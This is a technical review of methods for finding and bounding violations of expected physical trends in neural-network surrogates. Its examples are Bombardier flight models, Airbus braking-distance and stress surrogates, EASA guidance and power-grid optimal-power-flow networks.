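The Bombardier engineers wanted to set the balance themselves, so Ben Braiek and colleagues added a factor β that multiplies the automatic weight. β defaults to 1, and higher values give the physical rules more priority. The researchers describe only values above 1, although a user worried about accuracy would want a lower one. They report no results for values other than the default. *DIM* (2025), which also adds a penalty for broken trends, reports that moderate weights consistently worked best.

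### Fewer violations, mixed effects on error

The researchers retrained the networks separately on the counterexamples from each search method, using only those around the training flights. They then checked the counterexamples around the held-out flights.

| Model | Search method | Counterexamples before | Counterexamples after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Random sampling | 5,267 | 1,012 | 80.8% |
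| Angle of attack | Particle swarm | 39,551 | 5,747 | 85.5% |
| Angle of attack | Genetic algorithm | 2,850 | 636 | 77.7% |
| Anti-icing | Random sampling | 509 | 0 | 100% |
| Anti-icing | Particle swarm | 20,545 | 18 | 99.9% |
| Anti-icing | Genetic algorithm | 459 | 4 | 99.1% |

The counts before retraining don't match those from the search, where the swarm found only about 2,800 angle-of-attack counterexamples around held-out flights. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Duplicates can't account for all of it, because the random-sampling counts differ too and random sampling produced no duplicates.

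Ben Braiek and colleagues conclude that methods which find more counterexamples also lead to better repairs. The percentages can't support this, because the team tested each retrained network only on counterexamples from its own search method. They did not test the network repaired with the genetic algorithm on the swarm's counterexamples, which may be harder to fix.

The next table gives the root-mean-square error on held-out flights.

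| Output | Before | After, random sampling | After, particle swarm | After, genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | 0.498° | 0.497° | 0.996° | 0.444° |
| Skin temperature, first sensor | 4.088°C | 4.729°C | 4.422°C | 3.979°C |
| Skin temperature, second sensor | 7.524°C | 7.921°C | 6.826°C | 7.163°C |

Retraining on the swarm's counterexamples doubled the error in angle of attack. The researchers had expected the data term to prevent any substantial loss of fit. They attribute the increase to the density of counterexamples. This is plausible because, going by the search counts, the swarm supplied about 21 counterexamples per training flight, while the genetic algorithm supplied fewer than two.

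The genetic algorithm, the weakest search method, was the only one whose counterexamples lowered the error for all three outputs. The paper attributes this to the quality of its counterexamples. But the study had no comparison network that received the same extra training without a penalty, so some of the improvement may come from that training. For anti-icing, each held-out part contained only nine flights, and the paper doesn't report how much the errors varied between parts, so changes of a few percent could be due to chance.

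### Whether consistency is worth a larger error

The Bombardier collaborators defended the less accurate network. They argued that in some engineering applications, a model with an average error of 1° that follows the physical trends can be more useful than one with an error of 0.5° that often violates them.

This is most convincing for what-if questions, where an engineer needs the difference between two predictions. In the invented example, flying 5% faster lowers the correct angle by 0.56°. A model that is 1° too high at both speeds predicts this change perfectly. But a model that is 0.5° too low at the original speed and 0.5° too high at the new one predicts a rise of 0.44°, even though its errors are only half as large.

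The argument works only if the 1° error is mostly a constant offset, and the paper gives no evidence that it is. The swarm's counterexamples may instead have made the network less responsive to speed and weight, which would also remove the penalty. A model that did not respond to them at all would miss the whole 0.56° change. The engineers could have checked this with the data they had by comparing the predicted and measured changes in angle between pairs of real flights.

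An error of 1° is large when an engineer needs the angle itself. In the invented example, it is equivalent to misjudging the airspeed by 7% to 10%. The measured flights also obey physics, so a larger error on them is a departure from physics too. The original network broke a rule on only about 1.1% of valid random alterations.

The engineers' choice also leaves out the network retrained with the genetic algorithm, which had an error of 0.444° and passed 78% of the counterexamples it had previously failed. It looks like the best of the angle-of-attack models, unless a stronger search would find many failures in it.

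### Rechecking old failures and searching for new ones

Ben Braiek and colleagues don't appear to have run such a search on any of the repaired networks. They describe taking the counterexamples already found around held-out flights and checking whether the violations "stay or disappear". The reductions of 78% to 100% therefore apply to failures found before the repairs. They do show that the repairs extend to flights outside the training data, so the networks did more than memorise the examples.

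However, rechecking a fixed list of failures will miss any new violations that retraining creates elsewhere. Some old failures would also disappear after almost any retraining, especially those barely above the tolerance. This matters most for anti-icing, where the network's predictions jumped between the 90 flights it was trained on. A second network trained on the same flights would probably jump in different places, so it could pass most of the old tests without being any smoother. Retraining without the penalty and rechecking the same list would show how much of the reduction in failures the penalty caused.

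Results from other fields suggest that a fresh search for failures after retraining would matter. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that one group of repaired image classifiers was 67.9% accurate under a weak attack but only 23.8% accurate under a stronger one. In software security, *P2Patch* (2026) bypassed 41% of patches that had blocked the original exploit. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that every defence needs testing against an attack designed with full knowledge of the finished defence.

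For the aircraft models, this would mean rerunning the swarm on every repaired network with the same budget and reporting the largest violation as well as the count. For angle of attack, engineers could use a grid, which would be a better test. Only speed and weight vary continuously, since slats have two positions and flaps have a few fixed settings. A grid of 500 speeds by 500 weights takes 250,000 predictions for each combination of slat and flap settings, compared with 903,000 altered flights in the larger swarm search. It would show where the trends fail across the operating envelope, except for faults narrower than the grid spacing.

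### Enforcing a trend with a solver

In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) make the fresh search part of training and run it with a logic solver. Their networks, like Bombardier's, consist of units that pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. The program translates each unit into linear conditions, and the solver checks whether any input meets them all while breaking the trend. Given enough time, the solver will find a violation if one exists.

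For each training example, the solver changes only the inputs that have a known trend. If the output should rise with an input, the solver finds the smaller value with the highest prediction and the larger value with the lowest. Sivaraman and colleagues then give all three points the same new label, which for numerical outputs is the average of their predictions. Suppose a network values otherwise identical houses with three, four and five rooms at $230,000, $200,000 and $185,000, and the four-room house is the training example. All three houses get the label $205,000, even though the four-room house's real price was known. This removes the reversal but teaches the network a flat response and discards the real price, whereas the Bombardier penalty keeps the measured values.

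In 11 tests, such as predicting house prices and fuel economy, this retraining reduced the number of test examples with a violation by 21% to 100%, with an average of 62%. These results are less impressive than Bombardier's but more informative, because a violation counts as fixed only if it is absent from the new network. The error often fell as well. When the network learned that house prices fall as crime rises, its mean squared error dropped from 14.37 to 11.66.

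Retraining alone doesn't guarantee the trend, so Sivaraman and colleagues add a correction when the network makes a prediction. For a rising trend, the corrected output is

F(x) = max f(x′), over all x′ ≤ x that match x in the inputs without a trend.

Raising x can only add candidates to the maximum, so F cannot fall. The proof holds for any network f, even if the search for x′ stays inside the operating envelope. An engineer could therefore apply the correction to the Bombardier networks without relying on predictions for impossible flights. However, the output tends to be flat wherever the correction takes effect.

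The correction barely changed the accuracy of the original networks. But when Sivaraman and colleagues selected the retrained networks with the fewest counterexamples, the corrected predictions had a higher error than those of the original networks, so pushing too hard for consistency reduced accuracy here too.

The solver needed a few seconds for the correction because it started from a known input. Searching all inputs for the worst violating pair took 48 minutes for a single trend, in a fuel-economy network with just 12 units per layer. An exact check of the larger angle-of-attack network with the same solver could take far longer.

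*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) gets around this by changing the network's design. It confines an intermediate result of a complex network between the outputs of two much simpler ones, so the solver only has to examine the simple networks. During training, the method searches for violating pairs and increases the penalty weight for as long as a violation persists. After training, it alternates between finding violations and removing them until the solver proves that none remain. If time runs out first, it still returns a certified upper bound on the largest violation.

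SMiLE reached zero violations on all nine monotonicity tasks, but each task had only one input. Its constraints can include a tolerance on the output, so they could express both kinds of Bombardier rule. But the permitted inputs form a box, so coupled limits on inputs such as speed and altitude would need extra constraints.

A newer network design can be checked without searching for violations. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network f = g − h from two networks whose outputs can never fall when an input rises. In a box of inputs with lowest corner a and highest corner b, f must lie between g(a) − h(b) and g(b) − h(a), so evaluating g and h at the two corners gives a limit on how much the prediction can vary. For anti-icing, this could prove that small input changes never make the predicted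 temperature jump by more than a stated amount. Accuracy fell only slightly in their tests. On a simulated pendulum, three-layer networks of this kind explained 98.8% of the variation in the output, compared with 99.4% for ordinary ones.

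## Aircraft braking distance: bounding where the expected trend fails

Researchers at Airbus and in Toulouse measured how much of the input space violates an expected trend, whereas a search like Bombardier's produces a list of failures that grows for as long as the search runs. For a small network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance, they proved that the trend fails in at least 1.39% and at most 1.61% of the space they examined. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) presents the method, and Vidot's doctoral thesis, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022), gives a full account of it.

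### Why the aircraft would carry a surrogate

Manufacturers already model such systems numerically with physical equations. Vidot sees no difficulty in qualifying these models because experts can vouch for the equations, but the models need too much computation to run on board. A small network could replace them there. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) cites a European standard for systems that warn pilots when the aircraft is about to run off the end of the runway.

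A rough formula shows which trends to expect. If an aircraft of mass m touches down at speed v and brakes with a steady force F, the brakes must absorb its kinetic energy, so it stops within

d = m v² / (2F).

Braking distance rises with speed. It also rises with weight if the braking force F stays the same, but where tyre grip limits the braking, a heavier aircraft can brake harder, which largely cancels the effect of its weight. A wet runway or a faulty brake reduces F and lengthens the stop. A surrogate that violates this last trend could predict a shorter stop with damaged brakes, and the pilots might get no warning.

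The case study tests only the trend for brakes. Speed, weight and a wet runway appear in a simplified example that Vidot uses to explain the method.

### The brake states

The network has 15 inputs and two layers of 30 and 29 units. Thirteen inputs take discrete values, and ten of these describe the aircraft's four brakes. Each brake is in one of five modes, from best to worst: normal, altered, emergency, burst and released. For each mode, one input gives the number of brakes in it and another gives the difference between the left and right sides. These inputs determine the modes of the two brakes on each side, but not which brake is in which mode, so there are 15 possible combinations per side and 225 for the whole aircraft.

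One brake state is worse than another if at least one brake is in a worse mode and none is in a better mode. Some pairs of states cannot be ranked this way. For example, a state with one normal brake and one released brake is neither better nor worse than a state with two altered brakes, so the rule does not apply to that pair. In the 10,800 pairs that can be ranked, the predicted distance should not fall when the worse state replaces the better one and all other inputs stay the same.

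### Writing a network as a mixed-integer linear program

A linear program is a set of linear equations and inequalities, and a solver looks for values that satisfy them all. In a mixed-integer linear program, some of the variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, the solver either finds a solution or proves that none exists.

The units in the braking network are rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each one computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and returns y = max(0, z). This function has a kink at zero, so no single linear equation describes it. Vidot uses a standard encoding that adds a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and a constant M at least as large as z can get in either direction:

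- y ≥ z and y ≥ 0;
- y ≤ z + M(1 − a);
- y ≤ M a.

If a hypothetical unit has z = 2u − 3 and its input u lies between 0 and 4, then z lies between −3 and 5, so M = 5 is large enough.

| Input u | z | Switch at 0 | Switch at 1 | Only possible output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 | y ≥ 0 and y ≤ −1, impossible | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | y ≥ 3 and y ≤ 0, impossible | y ≥ 3 and y ≤ 3 | 3 |

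In both cases the constraints allow only the output that the network would compute. If M were 2, no value of y would satisfy the constraints at u = 4, where z is 5. The analysis would then exclude that input without warning and miss any violation there.

Setting M too large is safe but slows the solver. Solvers start with an easier problem in which the switches can take fractional values. At u = 1 the correct output is 0, but the easier problem allows any output up to 2 when M is 5, and up to 24.5 when M is 50. The looser the easier problem, the more combinations of switches the solver has to try. Vidot lists tighter values of M as a remaining improvement.

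### Looking for a pair that breaks the trend

To test the trend, Vidot puts two copies of the network into one program, which gives it 118 switches. The first copy receives an input x₁ and the second an input x₂ with worse brakes and everything else the same. He then adds the condition

h(x₁) ≥ h(x₂) + ε,

where h is the predicted distance and ε is a small positive number that stops ties from counting. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the trend holds for every pair in the region it examined. The check is directional, like Bombardier's sampled tests, so a network that ignored the brakes entirely would still pass.

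Other methods check a trend by proving that the gradient has the right sign everywhere. This works for continuous inputs such as speed, but the number of faulty brakes is always a whole number. A network's output could dip between one faulty brake and two and still be higher at two, so the gradient would have the wrong sign only at values that no aircraft can have. Changing one brake from normal to altered also changes four inputs at once (two totals and two left-right differences), so the gradient for any one input isn't informative. Vidot's program avoids both problems by comparing only the permitted states.

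### Splitting the space and refining the cells

One counterexample in a large region leaves open whether the trend fails at a single point or everywhere. Vidot therefore runs a second check for the opposite, a pair that obeys the trend. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the space of pairs into cells of equal size.
2. Check whether any pair in a cell breaks the trend. If none does, the trend holds throughout the cell.
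3. Otherwise, check whether any pair in the cell obeys the trend. If none does, the trend fails throughout. If some do, the cell is mixed.
4. Split the mixed cells into smaller ones and return to step 2.

The cells in which the trend fails throughout give a lower bound on the share of the space where it fails. Adding the mixed cells gives an upper bound.

In the simplified example, the cells are ranges of speed and weight, and each pair compares a dry runway with a wet one. The whole space starts as one mixed cell, so the share where the trend fails could be anything from 0% to 100%. After a split into four, the trend fails throughout three cells and the fourth is mixed, which gives bounds of 75% and 100%. The fourth cell is then split into four parts, each a sixteenth of the space. The trend fails throughout one part and holds throughout another, and the other two are mixed, so the bounds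 become 81.25% and 93.75%. Further splits can only tighten the bounds, because they don't change the result for cells where the trend is already known to fail or hold throughout.

The bounds also depend on how the program handles solver timeouts. The printed pseudocode would count a cell as passing if the first check timed out. An implementation has to treat such a cell as undecided, or the upper bound is no longer proven. Vidot mentions no timeouts in the braking case.

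For the braking network, the first round used one cell for each pair of brake states. The second separated the values of the other discrete inputs, and the last three divided the two continuous inputs more and more finely.

| Round | Cells if the whole space were split | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
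| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

The first round proved the trend for about 9,550 pairs of brake states, whatever the other inputs were, and found about three pairs that the network orders wrongly under all conditions. Going by the percentages, the solver examined roughly 940,000 cells over the five rounds, less than 1% of the finest grid. The whole analysis took under ten hours on a laptop.

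In the last three rounds the gap between the bounds shrank from 0.83 to 0.43 to 0.22 percentage points. It halves each time because the remaining mixed cells lie along the boundary between regions where the trend holds and regions where it fails. Each further halving would take about twice as much work as the one before, which is practical with two continuous inputs but not with many.

### What the share leaves out

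More computation narrows these bounds, and neighbouring counterexamples don't inflate them as they inflated Bombardier's count. The upper bound also means that the trend holds in at least 98.39% of the space, which no search could establish.

The percentage refers to pairs of brake states, but a landing involves only one state. Averaged over the other inputs, about 160 of the 10,800 pairs fail (1.5%). These failures could all come from one overestimate of the braking distance with four normal brakes, since the other 224 states are all worse, or they could involve most of the 225 states. We also can't tell from a failing pair which of its two predictions is wrong, and only an underestimate is dangerous.

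The choice of pairs also affects the figure. Many of the 10,800 are large jumps, such as four normal brakes against four released ones, which even a poor network should put in the right order. Only 600 pairs differ by a single step, with one brake moving to the next worse mode. If the trend held for those 600, it would hold for the rest, because every larger change is a chain of single steps. The share of the 600 that fail would be a stricter measure, and I expect it to be higher.

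The share also doesn't reflect how large the violations are, so a distance that is a metre too short counts the same as one 500 metres too short. Vidot leaves this to future work and proposes adding up the differences h(x₁) − h(x₂) over the failing cells. A solver can also search for the single largest difference, as researchers have done for power grids.

Every cell also has the same weight, so a pair of states with several burst brakes counts as much as one that crews meet far more often. The method returns the location of each failing cell, so an airline with records of its landings could weight the cells by how often its aircraft are in them.

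A network can follow every expected trend and still predict too short a braking distance. Ducoffe describes a statistical safeguard that finds the largest underestimate in 181,000 calibration cases and adds it to every prediction. Before this correction, more than half of the predictions on test cases were too short. Afterwards, the probability of a short prediction was guaranteed to be at most 4 in 10,000, but the mean squared error rose from under 6 to at least 94. The guarantee depends on how often each condition occurs, so it is only as reliable as the sample of conditions used to calculate it. The correction also can't fix predictions that violate a trend, because adding the same distance to two predictions leaves their order unchanged.

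### Attacks and proofs on a stress surrogate

Airbus has also compared searches with proofs on a larger network. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) tests prototype networks that predict 81 stresses in an aircraft's structure from 216 loads. Maintenance programmes tend to assume the worst case for a whole fleet. Stress estimates for each aircraft would allow individual schedules, but the simulations that produce them take too long for routine use.

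Under the invariance rule here, if every load changes by at most 5%, each predicted stress may change by at most 5%, or by at most 1 on the model's scale if the prediction lies between −10 and 10. Like Bombardier's invariance rule, this rule can fail a correct model. Suppose one load contributes 100 to a stress and another contributes −80, for a total of 20. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the total becomes 105 − 76 = 29, an increase of 45%. A failure therefore shows that the prediction is sensitive, but not that it is wrong. Ducoffe and colleagues want to investigate looser limits.

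They applied three methods to 1,000 test points. The first is an adversarial search that follows the gradient for 20 small steps. The second encloses each unit's output between straight lines and carries these bounds through the network. This method is fast and can prove a point stable, but it proves nothing if the bounds are too wide. The third is an exact mixed-integer program. The table compares a model after 2 passes through the training data with one after 500.

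| Method | Unstable / stable points, 2 passes | Time | Unstable / stable points, 500 passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | 442 / none proved | 10.7 s | 448 / none proved | 11.5 s |
| Straight-line bounds | none proved / 554 | 3.3 s | none proved / 529 | 3.4 s |
| Exact program | 442 / 558 | 267 s | 448 / 552 | 1,091 s |
| All three in sequence | 442 / 558 | 16.6 s | 448 / 552 | 320 s |

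The search found every unstable point, and the exact program then proved that none were left. This is encouraging for testers who can only run a search, but failures were easy to find in these models because almost half of the points were unstable. Ducoffe and colleagues expect counterexamples to become harder to find once they train the models for stability.

The exact program finished every point within its 300-second limit at this network size. But it took four times as long on the model with more training, even though both models have the same number of units. In the combined sequence for that model, the last 23 points took 307 of the 320 seconds.

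The more serious limit is that the stress proofs cover only a small box around each of the 1,000 points, whereas the braking analysis covered every permitted input. Vidot's method of splitting cells won't close that gap, because halving the range of each of the 216 loads once would create about 10⁶⁵ cells. Researchers have met the same limit in aircraft collision avoidance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of verification tools for that task in which no tool was both complete and scalable.

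### European guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for learned models in the second issue of a concept paper, published in March 2024. EASA applies all of the paper's objectives for developing and verifying learned models to surrogates, but says the paper isn't definitive guidance. Under two of the objectives, manufacturers should verify that a trained model is stable throughout its operating envelope and robust in adverse conditions. Neither objective sets an acceptable share of failing inputs.

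For robustness, EASA suggests using mixed-integer solvers to find adversarial inputs, which developers can then add to the training data. It considers formal methods promising but "limited to local evaluations". The stress study fits that description well, while the braking study goes beyond local evaluation, though for a network with only 59 hidden units.

Under another objective, the manufacturer should verify that converting a trained model into the version that runs on the aircraft hasn't harmed the model's properties. EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods. The braking result would need such a check, since Ducoffe warns that a proof about a trained network may no longer hold once the network is installed on board.

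Vidot argues that a known failing region need not rule out certification, because regulators judge the safety of the whole system. A conventional function could take over in the cells where the trend fails. Christensen and colleagues built a similar system for collision avoidance, in which a lookup table supplies the answer wherever the network is known to be wrong. They could check every entry because the specification is itself a table. For braking distance, engineers would have to run the reference model in the failing cells to find out which predictions to replace.

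The rules were still in development in 2026. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

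*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools or methods satisfy the objectives. There are demonstrations, such as *IPC Project ForMuLA*, in which EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the braking study, states that future regulations may require formal checks of trends.

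The amount of evidence a surrogate needs will also depend on its use. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Under that principle, a stress surrogate whose predictions engineers recheck by simulation would need less evidence than one whose unchecked predictions determine the maintenance schedule.

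## Power grids: finding the worst violation over all loads

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) computes the largest violation a surrogate can produce at any load in a stated range. Vidot's analysis of the braking network gives the share of inputs where a trend fails, but not how badly it fails. For a power grid, the size of the violation matters more, because a line's own protection will switch it off if it carries three times its current limit, whereas a 1% overload is a nuisance.

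### What optimal power flow computes

A transmission grid consists of nodes, which engineers call buses, and the lines between them. Customers draw power at some buses and generators supply it at others. Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet the demand at every bus within equipment limits. Grid and market operators solve it repeatedly as demand and renewable output change. A surrogate takes the demands and returns the settings, or the voltages they produce, almost instantly.

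Physics requires power balance, meaning that the power flowing into a bus equals the power flowing out. Physics also determines how power divides among parallel lines, so an operator can't choose its route. The limits on generators, lines and voltages come from the equipment. A generator has a minimum and a maximum output, and a line overheats if it carries too much power.

The full equations for alternating current (AC) are nonlinear and hard to solve. Many studies use the DC approximation, which still describes an AC grid but treats voltage magnitude as constant. Line flows then depend linearly on generation and demand.

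### A grid with two buses

An invented grid illustrates the worst-case problem. Bus A has a cheap generator, bus B has an expensive one, and the line between them can carry 60 MW. Demand ranges from 30 to 50 MW at A and from 60 to 100 MW at B, which is 60% to 100% of the maximum at each bus. In the cheapest plan, A's generator always meets the demand at A and fills the line by sending 60 MW to B, and B's generator supplies the rest.

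Suppose a surrogate predicts the output of A's generator as

ĝ = 60 + 0.8 d_A + 0.1 d_B,

where d_A and d_B are the demands, and B's generator makes up any shortfall. The line then carries ĝ − d_A = 60 − 0.2 d_A + 0.1 d_B.

| Demand at A | Demand at B | Predicted output at A | Flow on the line | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | 80 MW | 100 MW | 60 MW | 0 |
| 50 MW | 100 MW | 110 MW | 60 MW | 0 |
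| 50 MW | 60 MW | 106 MW | 56 MW | 0 |
| 32 MW | 95 MW | 95.1 MW | 63.1 MW | 3.1 MW |
| 30 MW | 100 MW | 94 MW | 64 MW | 4 MW |

The flow rises with demand at B and falls with demand at A, so the last row is the worst case. In the third row the surrogate is safe but wasteful, because the line could have carried another 4 MW of cheap power.

If the two demands were always at the same percentage of their maximum, as in the first two rows, the line would carry exactly 60 MW. The surrogate's worst-case violation is therefore either 4 MW or zero, depending on which loads the tester considers possible.

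### Putting the network inside the optimisation

Venzke and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 50 units on the DC version of the problem. As in the example, one generator, located at the "slack bus", makes up the difference between predicted generation and demand. Total power therefore balances by construction, and the line flows come from the grid equations, so every violation in the study breaches an equipment limit rather than a physical law.

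For the generators, the worst-case problem is:

maximise max(ĝ − g_max, g_min − ĝ, 0) over all loads d between 0.6 d_max and d_max, where ĝ = f(d).

Here f is the neural network, and the outer maximum runs over all generators. The solver searches over loads and computes the network's output in a single mixed-integer program, using the same kind of encoding as the braking analysis. A second program does the same for line limits.

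As it runs, the solver keeps a lower bound on the worst violation, based on the worst load it has found, and an upper bound, based on the parts of the problem it has not yet ruled out. When the two bounds are equal, no load in the range can cause a larger violation than the one found. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still guaranteed to hold, but it may be much too high. In the two-bus grid, stopping early might show only that the worst overload is between 3.1 and 20 MW.

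The gap closed in all of these runs. On average, preparing the bounds for each network took 3.4 minutes on a laptop, and solving both programs took 1.4 minutes.

However, one shortcut weakens the claim that the search is exact. To save time, Venzke and colleagues identified units that were always on or always off across the sampled loads and fixed them in that state, which removed 56.5% of the switches on average. A unit that never changed state in the data could still change at an unsampled load. The program excludes such loads, just as it would if the constant M were too small. The violations it reports are real, but there could be worse ones among the excluded loads. Venzke and colleagues could have avoided this by fixing only the units whose computed bounds prove that they cannot switch.

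### Why sampling misses the worst loads

The researchers also recorded the worst violation among all 100,000 training and test loads. The figures below are averages over five networks per grid.

| Grid | Maximum total demand | Generator violation, sampled | Generator violation, solver | Line violation, sampled | Line violation, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 315 MW | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.8 MW | 1.9 MW |
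| 39 buses | 6,254 MW | 51.9 MW | 270.6 MW | 37.2 MW | 120.0 MW |
| 57 buses | 1,251 MW | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW | 0 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 4,242 MW | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| 162 buses | 7,239 MW | 228.0 MW | 1,563.3 MW | 180.0 MW | 974.1 MW |
| 300 buses | 23,526 MW | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

On the 118-bus grid, the largest generator violation averaged 8 MW across the test loads. The worst sampled load gave a violation of 149 MW, but the solver found one of 998 MW, nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum demand.

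Sampling did well on the 9-bus grid, which has only three loads, so 100,000 samples cover the whole range of load combinations. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If they were equal in size and each varied independently and evenly between 60% and 100% of its maximum, total demand would stay between about 76.5% and 83.5% of the maximum in 99.7% of samples, because high and low loads offset each other. Sampling would almost never produce an evening with every load near its peak, which is the first case an operator would ask about.

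About half of the worst generator violations occurred at the slack bus, where the errors of all the other predictions add up. The worst line violations were mostly on lines connected to that bus. Spreading that combined error over several generators might therefore help as much as a better neural network would.

### Optimality conditions in training

A year later, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, tried to reduce the worst violation during training. They used the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which identify the cheapest solution. Each limit has a price, which is the saving from relaxing it by one megawatt, and the price is zero unless the limit constrains the solution. In the two-bus grid, the line's price is the cost difference between the two generators. A second set of layers predicted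 these prices, and training penalised any mismatch between prices, settings and limits. Calculating the penalty doesn't require a solver's answer, so half of the 100,000 sampled loads could be used for training without one.

The next table gives the worst-case violations. It includes a simpler method that penalised only breaches of generator limits, with an exponentially growing penalty.

| Grid and limit | Ordinary network | Exponential penalty | All optimality conditions |
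|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses, generators | 365 MW | 144 MW | 133 MW |
| 39 buses, lines | 146 MW | 87 MW | 54 MW |
| 118 buses, generators | 572 MW | 177 MW | 209 MW |
| 118 buses, lines | 252 MW | 114 MW | 95 MW |
| 162 buses, generators | 1,725 MW | 672 MW | 696 MW |
| 162 buses, lines | 1,224 MW | 657 MW | 475 MW |

The optimality conditions cut the worst case by about 60% throughout. But for generators, the simple penalty did slightly better on two of the three grids, so the conditions improved on it mainly for the lines. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis also chose the penalty weights that gave the lowest worst-case generator violation, an advantage the ordinary network didn't have. Training took almost three times as long.

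### Alternating current: predicting power or voltage

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (October 2025), Giraud, Nellikath and colleagues moved to the full AC equations and grids of up to 793 buses, and compared two designs.

A power network predicts the output and voltage of each generator, which an operator can set. A conventional solver then has to solve the grid equations iteratively to find the flows and voltages elsewhere. The verification tool can't handle that iteration, so the proofs cover only the generators. A voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus. Multiplying these voltages by a fixed matrix gives the currents, and multiplying voltage by current gives the power, so the tool can check line flows too. The voltage network is also faster because it doesn't need the solver. On the 793-bus grid, it was about 60,000 times faster than ordinary optimisation, while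 the power network was 140 times faster.

Any set of voltages obeys the laws of physics for some pattern of demand, but the drawback of the voltage design is that this may not be the pattern the operator entered. On a line with very low impedance, even a voltage error of 1% of the nominal value can cause a current error of 50 times the grid's base current.

### Bound propagation during training

A mixed-integer program takes too long to solve at every step of training, so Giraud and colleagues used bound propagation, which computes a guaranteed range for each quantity from the ranges before it. In the two-bus grid, ĝ lies between 90 and 110 MW and demand at A is at least 30 MW, so the flow can't exceed 110 − 30 = 80 MW and the overload can't exceed 20 MW. This bound is five times the true maximum of 4 MW because it combines the output for a demand of 50 MW at A with a demand of 30 MW there.

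The study's method, α-CROWN, passes straight-line functions of the inputs through the network instead of plain ranges, much like the straight-line bounds in the Airbus stress study. In the example, the terms 0.8 d_A and −d_A would combine to −0.2 d_A, and the bound would be exactly 4 MW. In a real network the bound is still somewhat loose, and α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten it. The final bound changes smoothly enough with the network's weights that the training program can add it to the penalty and reduce it. The bound covers the whole load range, including loads absent from the training data.

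After training, the researchers used a stronger tool, α,β-CROWN, which also splits the problem into smaller pieces. It checks whether the violation always stays below a given threshold, such as 100 MW, so they narrowed down the worst case by repeating the check with different thresholds. Each check was limited to 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the others. Many searches hit that limit, and the results are upper bounds on the worst violation.

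The table shows violations of the generators' limits on real power, the part of AC power that does useful work. It gives them in megawatts, while the study uses units of 100 MW, the usual base for these test grids. "Bound-trained" networks were trained with the α-CROWN penalty.

| Grid and design | Worst on test set, ordinary | Worst on test set, bound-trained | Verified bound, ordinary | Verified bound, bound-trained |
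|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses, power | 0 | 0 | 237 MW | 131 MW |
| 57 buses, voltage | 10 MW | 30 MW | 6,889 MW | 73 MW |
| 118 buses, power | 0 | 0 | 606 MW | 114 MW |
| 118 buses, voltage | 121 MW | 148 MW | 7,098 MW | 232 MW |
| 300 buses, power | 0 | 0 | 2,973 MW | 1,650 MW |
| 300 buses, voltage | 380 MW | 370 MW | 17,185 MW | 1,720 MW |
| 793 buses, power | 0 | 0 | 3,886 MW | 411 MW |
| 793 buses, voltage | 75 MW | 76 MW | 382,000 MW | 466 MW |

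The true worst case lies between the tested figure and the verified one. For the bound-trained voltage network on 118 buses, the range is 148 to 232 MW, which is narrow enough for an engineer to use. For the ordinary voltage network on 793 buses, it is 75 to 382,000 MW, and the upper figure is 29 times the grid's total demand. The first version of the paper gave 8,600 MW for an ordinary voltage network on the same grid, so bounds this loose are of little use as measurements.

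Bound training lowered the verified bounds on the voltage networks' worst violation by factors of 10 to 820, but the worst violation found on the test set hardly changed, and it rose on the two smaller grids. Much of the improvement may therefore come from networks that are easier for the tool to bound rather than safer. Giraud and colleagues attribute the very large values for ordinary networks to loose bounds. An adversarial search over the load range would find larger violations than the test set did and show how much of the improvement is real.

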